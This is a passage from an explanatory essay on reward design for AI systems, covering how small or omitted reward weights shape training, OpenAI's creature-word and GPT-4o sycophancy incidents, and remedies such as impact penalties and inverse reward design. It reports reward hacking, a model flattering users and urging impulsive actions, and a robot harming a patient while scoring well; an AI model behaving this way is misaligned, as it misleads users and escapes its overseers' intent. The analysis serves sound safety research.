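If F starts with a share of one half and is to receive at least 95 per cent, the right-hand side is 10. With a gap of 0.004, any β up to 0.0004 is enough to give F that share.

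Training can also produce a strong habit when the reward contains no preference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses training that maximizes expected reward without a penalty. The size of each outcome's update depends on its advantage multiplied by its current probability. If two outcomes are equally good but start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the first receives a 50% larger update and pulls further ahead. An agent trained without a preference between the two pipeline routes may therefore send every pipeline through the village because of chance events early in training.

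### When the size of a weight cancels out

Some training methods rescale rewards in a way that almost removes the difference between a small weight and a large one. One is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

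Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and brevity, scored from 0 to 1, has a weight of 0.01.

| Answer | Brevity | Reward | Advantage among the three correct answers | Advantage when the group includes the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 0 | 1.000 | −1.22 | 0.57 |
| Correct, medium | 0.5 | 1.005 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Correct, short | 1 | 1.010 | 1.22 | 0.59 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.005 | – | −1.73 |

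If the group includes a wrong answer, the advantages of the long and short correct answers differ by only 0.02. If it contains only the three correct answers, they differ by 2.45, about 106 times as much. In that case, reducing the weight from 0.01 to 0.0001 would leave the advantages almost unchanged, but reducing it to zero would make them all zero.

*APR* (2026), which trains models to stop checking an answer they have already reached, derives the general result. Let b be the weight of the length penalty. If every answer in a group is correct, the advantage is

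−b·(length − average length) / (b·σ + ε)

where σ is the standard deviation of the lengths and ε is a tiny constant. When b·σ is much larger than ε, b cancels. The weight matters again only when it is small enough for b·σ to be comparable with ε.

This happens more often as a model improves. If each answer independently has a 0.5 probability of being correct, all eight answers in a group are correct 0.4 per cent of the time. At 0.9, this rises to 43 per cent, and at 0.99 to 92 per cent. A minor preference can therefore have little influence early in training but a lot once the model has mastered the main task.

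The danger to the main task is smaller in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) warns that even slight changes in a length penalty can redirect training, because correct but long answers may get negative advantages when 15 of 16 answers are correct. If the penalty is subtracted from a reward of 1 and the wrong answer gets 0, a correct answer can get a negative advantage only if its penalty is above 1/16, so a preference worth at most 0.01 couldn't cause this. If all 16 are correct, any positive weight on the penalty gives longer-than-average answers a negative advantage.

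In GRPO, a reward term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much the term varies within the group, much as a swing weight depends on the range. *MO-GRPO* (2025) finds that GRPO favours reward terms with high variance and that this makes reward hacking more likely. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training models to recommend items, considers a reward equal to the share of 40 people who named an item. Scaling rewards by group can give an item that one person named the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. The paper calls this a worst case, and one model trained successfully with the averaged reward once the method also controlled the length of the model's lists.

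### Experiments that turn one weight down

*HAPO* (2025) comes closest to testing a small weight against no weight at all. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Averaged over three sets of problems, the results were:

| Weight on shortness | Correct answers | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.1% | 7,710 |
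| 1 | 62.2% | 3,937 |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 4,085 |
| 0.1 | 59.0% | 3,934 |
| 0 | 66.0% | 5,674 |

Cutting the weight on the preference for short answers to a tenth changed the average length by 3 tokens, while deleting the preference added 1,740. A designer who concluded from the first result that the preference hardly mattered would have been wrong. *HAPO* suggests that GRPO's scaling may have partly offset the change in weight, but leaves this for later work. The averages also hide differences between the problem sets, and the result at a weight of 0.1 may not hold at a much smaller weight, such as 0.01. Deleting the preference improved accuracy, so whether to delete it depends on how much the designer values short answers.

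Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also found that moderate changes to a weight had little effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a weight of 1 on correctness and a weight of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 on staying under 4,000 tokens. With GRPO, reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

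Liu and colleagues attribute this to writing a short answer being much easier than solving a hard problem. In their training runs, a smaller model earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, changing its weight had a steadier effect. So a term's weight may be a poor guide to its influence on training, especially if the term is easy to satisfy.

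In tests by Liu and colleagues, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation didn't solve the problem. In a task where a model had to call software tools, the reward for correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and the reward for correct formatting from 0 to 1. The model formatted 76 per cent of its answers correctly with the division and none without it, though the formatting reward was still there. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so the result doesn't prove that the formatting reward was too small to affect training.

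Other experiments found much more sensitivity to the weight. In *APR*, a model trained with a penalty of 0.0002 per redundant token was 4 per cent more accurate than one trained with 0.0005, but shortened its answers by 4.4 per cent less. The average answer contained about 1,400 redundant tokens, so these small penalties added up to about 0.28 and 0.70 of the reward for a correct answer. *SCRIBE* (2026) divides the reward between a model's intermediate steps and its final result. With a weight of 0.3 on the steps, the model solved 63.3 per cent of a set of competition problems, compared with 51.7 per cent at either 0.1 or 0.5 and 33.4 per cent at 0.7.

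Giving an attribute more weight in the reward can even make that attribute worse. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models to draw diagrams of business processes. Giving correct syntax 60 per cent of the reward led to a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another version of the reward. The paper suggests that the model's answers already had similar syntax, so comparing them mainly on syntax provided little signal for learning. If so, small changes in weights may sometimes do harm by disrupting learning, and such harm is not evidence about whether human values are fragile.

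Apart from *HAPO*'s run with a weight of zero, these language-model experiments concern mistaken weights. None of them directly tests dropping a tiny preference, which would require gradually reducing its weight to a thousandth or a millionth and then deleting it, for agents of different capability.

### Creature metaphors in ChatGPT

The best-documented cases from deployed systems concern rewards that developers added. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* supplies a simple model of what can go wrong. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the learned reward is

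α·(true quality) + (1 − α)·(irrelevant feature)

With α = 0.99, the irrelevant feature has a weight of 0.01. Suppose an answer with the feature is worse by 0.005 in true quality than one without it. Its reward is still about 0.005 higher, and if the two answers were equally likely before training, training with β = 0.001 makes the one with the feature about 156 times as likely as the other.

A small share of the training data can give a preference a large weight, so that share is a poor measure of the weight. In an experiment reported in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), adding biased examples that made up 0.7 per cent of the data raised a reward model's preference for answers with lists from 51 to 77.5 per cent.

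OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a preference that the company added without noticing. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and the use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase didn't look alarming at the time, but a larger one followed with GPT-5.4. The optional Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

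OpenAI compared answers that contained the two words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with the words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined. The company applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of the words increased by nearly the same proportion when the model wasn't using it.

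OpenAI says that training made creature words more common in the model's answers, and that it then used some of those answers for further training. The company found many such answers in the data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction OpenAI added to its coding tool to forbid talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

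OpenAI says that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors. The preference was strong in a small part of training and then spread beyond it, rather than starting tiny and growing. The figure of 76.2 per cent is the share of datasets in which creature words scored higher, and doesn't show how much higher they scored. A rise of 175 per cent can still leave a word rare. If 1 response in 10,000 had mentioned goblins before, about 1 in 3,600 would have done so afterwards.

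If a designer deletes a preference from the reward after training has begun, the reward no longer encourages that preference, but the model keeps the habits it has already learned, and the examples already in its data remain.

### The GPT-4o update

A year earlier, several changes that looked harmless separately had a much more serious effect when OpenAI combined them in an update to GPT-4o. The update, fully released on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

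The update combined changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.10 below an honest one, and each of three new signals scores it 0.04 higher. With any one of the new signals, the honest answer still wins by 0.06. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.02, even though the main reward's weight hasn't changed. Keeney and Raiffa warned about the same problem when analysts test minor objectives one at a time, but here the developer is adding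 terms instead of deleting them.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model generally did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An evaluation based on users' immediate approval can have the same flaw as a reward based on their ratings, so better scores on both may come from that shared flaw.

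Small changes in behaviour also matter more when many people use a system. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them received ten answers a week and an update made one more answer in every 1,000 harmfully flattering, users would receive 5 million more such answers each week.

OpenAI calls its account of the cause an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". Measuring how much each one contributed would require training versions of the model with different combinations of the changes and comparing them, which OpenAI has not reported doing.

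## Ways to simplify without setting the weight to zero

If the full utility function is too much work to write, a designer can either leave a preference out only while that is safe or protect an attribute without giving it an exact weight. The factory that splits a budget of 1 between output and floor space is a useful test of these methods. If s is the share spent on floor space, true utility is (1 − s) − 0.01/s. The factory starts at s = 0.5, where utility is 0.48, and utility peaks at 0.8 when s = 0.1. An agent that ignores floor space reduces s to 0.001, where utility is about −9.

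### Revising the list of attributes

That agent improves the factory until s falls to 0.1, so the designer could let it maximize output for a while and then change its proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern the harm done by a fixed proxy, but they also model a designer who inspects the world at regular intervals and each time can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off.

Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately. To improve its proxy score, the agent might raise output by a millionth while destroying nearly all the floor space, ruining the factory before the first inspection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the agent is efficient, meaning that it never makes a change if it could score at least as well on the proxy by changing some attribute less and no attribute more. An efficient agent may still use up floor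 space, but only to produce more of something the proxy includes.

For such an agent, they prove that the designer should include in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resources. Any small change from the current state that raises the proxy score then also raises true utility. At s = 0.5, floor space is far less sensitive than output, so the designer can leave it out for now. Their sensitivities are equal at s = 0.1, and from then on the proxy should include floor space.

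The guarantee holds only if the agent moves slowly compared with the time between inspections. If it moves 0.05 of the budget each time, s is 0.1 at the eighth inspection, and the designer can stop there. If it moves 0.16, the designer sees s at 0.34, then 0.18, then 0.02, where utility is back to 0.48. Inspections are useless if the agent can get from 0.5 to 0.001 before the first one. The designer must also keep measuring the attributes that the proxy omits, such as floor space, even though the agent doesn't have to consider them. The agent must not interfere with the change of proxy.

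Developers already revise rewards in a similar way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, a simulated robot trains on it, and the language model revises the function after seeing the results. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns. The paper suggests this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients. If so, revision may do little to add an attribute left out at the start.

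The designer may also fail to notice that an omitted attribute is getting worse. One robot in the study learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to judge from video. People's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on patient-care tasks. These figures are rough because only two people gave ratings, and both had co-written the paper.

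### Holding the other attributes still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to forbid the agent from changing any attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy matches true utility when those attributes have their current values, every gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility, so the weights of the omitted attributes no longer matter.

The drawback is that the agent can't make worthwhile trades. In the factory, holding floor space at 0.5 leaves utility at 0.48. The same problem arises in the example of a system that recommends online content, if revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. These scores already use up all the resources, so a system that must keep diversity and well-being at 7 can't raise the total above 16.

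Combining the two remedies solves this problem in theory. At each inspection, the designer mentions only the most and the least sensitive attributes and freezes the others. In the example, the designer might start with revenue and well-being. The system moves both to 5, which raises the total to 18. The designer then mentions engagement quality and diversity, the system moves those to 5 as well, and the total reaches its maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best state when true utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex, which roughly means that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses at least as many resources as the one before. But the procedure requires a proxy that can include well-being, which the designers left out because it was hard to measure.

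It is also hard to freeze a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have instead tried to penalize changes to the world in general, on the assumption that its present state is a reasonable default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives three reasons why the world, left alone, reflects what people want. People have already changed it to suit themselves, they continue to do so, and some of their preferences, such as the one for oxygen, evolved to fit what was already there. These are reasons to expect a random change to do harm, but some attributes, such as floor space in the factory, are not now at their best level.

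*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one such penalty, attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, and the agent's reward for an action a becomes

reward − λ · (sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)|) / scale

Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(a₀) is how well it could do so after a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to store crates. The agent could store 100 after doing nothing, 60 after demolishing a storeroom and 140 after building another. With a scale of 100, the penalty is 0.4λ for either demolishing or building. Penalizing increases helps avoid giving the agent a reason to acquire or preserve particular abilities, but it also discourages harmless improvements.

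### How strong should the penalty be?

Too strong a penalty makes the agent useless, and too weak a penalty has no effect. The range between these depends on how change is measured. Suppose the factory's agent maximizes output minus λ times the floor space lost, so its objective is (1 − s) − λ(0.5 − s). Each unit of floor space it takes adds 1 to output and λ to the penalty. If λ is above 1 it takes nothing, and if λ is below 1 it takes everything it can, so no value of λ makes it prefer s = 0.1.

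If the penalty applies to the proportional loss, measured as the natural logarithm of 0.5/s, the objective's slope is −1 + λ/s. The agent then stops at s = λ, or stays at 0.5 if λ is greater than 0.5.

| λ | Penalty on absolute loss: s | True utility | Penalty on proportional loss: s | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | −9.00 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | −9.00 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
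| 0.2 | 0.001 | −9.00 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | −9.00 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1.01 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

With the second measure, the designer can make λ half or twice its best value and lose only 0.05.

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, analyses this choice for a finite list of plans. The agent maximizes u − I/R, where u is a plan's score, I is its impact on the world and R is the amount of impact the designer tolerates, equal to 1/λ. The agent prefers a plan with a higher score and a higher impact to another plan when R exceeds the difference in impact divided by the difference in score. It does nothing if R is small enough and ignores the penalty if R is large enough. TurnTrout recommends starting with a small R and raising it slowly until the agent does something useful.

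To do this safely, the designer needs a gap between the R at which acceptable plans appear and the R at which catastrophic ones do. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any acceptable plan, and the best acceptable plan scores 0.3 more than the worst. If I is the highest impact of an acceptable plan, one of these plans becomes optimal by R = I/0.3, or about 3.3I. No catastrophe can be optimal before R = 10I, so the designer can triple R from I/0.3 before there is any danger.

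In the factory, reducing s to 0.001 has only 1.25 times the impact of reducing it to 0.1 if impact means floor space lost, but 3.9 times the impact on the logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale is the better measure, and although its ratio is still well below 10, it works here because its penalty rises steeply as floor space runs out. TurnTrout also warns against starting at R = 1 just because it looks modest, since impact has no natural unit and R = 1 could already permit a catastrophe. TurnTrout suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time.

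### Treating the weight as unknown

A penalty makes the agent cautious about change everywhere. A more selective approach makes it cautious only where its designer could have overlooked something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it.

In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which she never thought about, and if it takes her reward literally, it may drive through. But every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour on her test maps, so not penalizing lava is no evidence that she doesn't mind it.

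The formal assumption is that a designer is likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(b · expected true reward in training)

The expectation is for an agent that follows the proxy, and b expresses how competent the robot takes its designer to be. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. The robot must then plan with some aversion to risk, because if it maximized the average over all the possible rewards, it would act as though their mean were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the highest worst-case score across a sample of likely rewards.

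In the simulations, the training maps had no lava and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when the robot had no lava sensor and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. The cautious robot had to infer the reward from behaviour planned on those labels instead of the raw numbers, which made it harder to work out what it should be unsure about.

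The method gives a cautious answer in the factory example. Suppose the designer tested an output-only proxy where s could not go below 0.5. If the true harm from crowding is c/s, then s = 0.5 is the best choice in that test for every c from 0 to 0.25, so the agent can't tell whether the designer cares about crowding. When s can go lower, the agent plans for c = 0.25, stays at s = 0.5 and gets 0.48. If the designer then says that c is at most 0.04, the agent moves to s = 0.2 and gets 0.75.

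This depends on the agent considering the right kind of reward. If it assumes that floor space has a constant value per unit, it can infer from the tests only that a unit of floor space is worth no more than a unit of output, so it concludes that less floor space is never worse and reduces s to 0.001. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless the possible rewards include a reasonable approximation to the true one, and they used only linear rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows nonlinear rewards but still needs a prior over possible rewards and a feasible way to update it.

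Caution about novelty can also make an agent miss good outcomes. A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead applies caution during training, by weakening updates where the reward is likely to be badly wrong. This can protect an omitted preference only if something about the situation makes the agent doubt its reward.

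### Asking only what could change the choice

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that agents would eventually ask their designers about uncertain rewards. Researchers in preference elicitation had already developed a rule for when to stop asking. For each option, the agent calculates its maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by choosing that option under any weight still consistent with the answers so far. It recommends the option with the lowest maximum regret. *RIGA* (2023), an algorithm based on this rule, stops once that regret falls below a tolerance δ.

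Design F has 70 more square metres than design A but a slightly lower V, so F's utility minus A's is 0.7w − 0.003. If the agent knows only that w is between 0 and 0.02, choosing A could lose up to 0.011 and choosing F up to 0.003, so it recommends F. Because 0.003 is below δ = 0.005, the agent asks no questions.

With δ = 0.001, the agent needs to know more, so it asks whether w is above 0.005, which means asking whether the designer would give up 0.0035 of V for 70 square metres. If so, F is certainly better. If not, A can lose at most 0.0005, so the agent recommends A. The agent needs only this one question and never learns w exactly. If A's only rival were E, with a V of 0.750, the agent wouldn't need to ask. The test of importance would also allow an analyst to delete floor space in that case.

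*UCP-Networks* (2013) also lets the agent stop when no question would improve the guarantee enough to justify the effort of asking it. Here the question cuts the maximum regret by at least 0.0025, from 0.003 to 0.0005 or less, so it isn't worth asking if answering takes more effort than that reduction is worth. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) chooses a question by considering only the weights that affect the comparison between the recommended option and the rival that might beat it by the most. The agent asks about whichever of these weights could reduce regret the most.

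In simulations with randomly generated decision problems, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found nearly optimal policies after fewer than 50 questions, which was fewer than one per unknown number in the reward function. The agent needed more questions to prove that the policies were nearly optimal.

The guarantee applies only to the options the agent has considered. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives this as a reason to estimate people's weights directly when the available policies keep changing. Suppose the designer has said that w is at most 0.005, and the agent must now choose between a tiny site with a V of 1 and a site of 50,000 square metres with a V of 0. On the original scale, the sites differ in f by 500. The larger site could be worse by 1 or better by 1.5, so the agent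 can't guarantee a regret below 1 without asking again. The paper also notes that the method sets no advance limit on the number of questions. Like the test of importance, the method can't produce a question about an attribute missing from the model of utility.

### Setting a minimum

A designer may find it easier to say how much floor space is enough than how much output a square metre is worth. The designer can remove floor space from what the agent maximizes but require s to be at least 0.05. The agent reduces s to 0.05 and produces 0.95 of output. Crowding lowers true utility by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, to 0.75, which is close to the best possible 0.8 and far above −9.

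The minimum doesn't have to be accurate. Any level from 0.05 to 0.2 gives at least 0.75, although 0.02 gives only 0.48. Keeping the crowding term would allow even more error, since a coefficient four times too large or too small also gives 0.75. But the designer would have to know that crowding grows as 1/s, and existing factories with plenty of room would provide little evidence of that. The designer can set a minimum knowing only roughly where crowding becomes serious.

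The agent has no reason to exceed a minimum, even when doing so would take few resources. If the minimum is 120 square metres, designs A and F both qualify, and the agent builds A and loses 0.004, exactly as if the designer had dropped the preference. Minimums also use up resources, so twenty attributes that each need 0.05 of the budget would leave nothing for output. An agent may also meet a minimum in a useless way, for example by adding corridors that count as floor space but don't relieve crowding.

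When outcomes are uncertain, floor space has lexical priority over output if the agent must reduce the chance of falling below the minimum as far as possible before it considers anything else. The agent may then spend the whole budget on tiny reductions in risk. The designer can avoid this by requiring, say, a 99 per cent chance of meeting the minimum, but has to choose the percentage.

In training, developers often enforce a requirement by subtracting a penalty for violating it, so they again have to choose its strength. If the factory's agent loses β for each unit by which s falls short of 0.05, it respects the minimum when β is above 1 and ignores it when β is below 1. Measuring the shortfall in units twice as large halves its numerical value, so the required β doubles. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports the same dependence on scale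 in an experiment where an agent had to avoid holes. When the researchers made each hole count for less, they needed a larger penalty parameter to get similar results.

One commenter on TurnTrout's post preferred strictly limiting impact over penalizing it, because a plan with an enormous score could outweigh any penalty. TurnTrout replied that the scores in the analysis can't exceed 1. A designer who can't cap the proxy's scores has a good reason to prefer a strict limit on impact, provided that the agent can always stay within it.

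### Staying close to a trusted policy

The methods above all require the designer to know something about the missing attribute or how to measure change. A designer who knows neither can keep the agent close to a policy that already behaves acceptably. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this kept true reward from collapsing in their simulations, but achieved little of the possible gain when the proxy left out political cost.

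*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies language models trained with automatic checkers, helps explain the limitation. A penalty for leaving the trusted policy restricts how much behaviour changes, but not in which direction. The penalty depends only on the two policies, not on whether a new answer is right or wrong. Similarly, an agent that moves away from its trusted policy receives the same penalty whether it gives up floor space that nobody needed or that people needed badly.

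Protection also depends on how rarely the trusted policy takes the harmful action. If it never chooses s below 0.5, an agent under a Kullback–Leibler penalty won't either, because doing so would make the divergence infinite. That rules out s = 0.001 but also s = 0.1. If the trusted policy instead chooses 0.5 almost always and 0.001 once in a million times, an agent trained to maximize output with a penalty strength of 0.05 chooses 0.001 about 2 per cent of the time. Halving the penalty strength to 0.025 raises that to 99.8 per cent.

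Developers can also stop training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment, which also limits how much good it can do. The designer may accept that if the system already works well. But an agent confined to what people already do can't discover a much better factory, and the main reason to give an agent an objective based on outcomes is to let it discover things that people don't know how to do.
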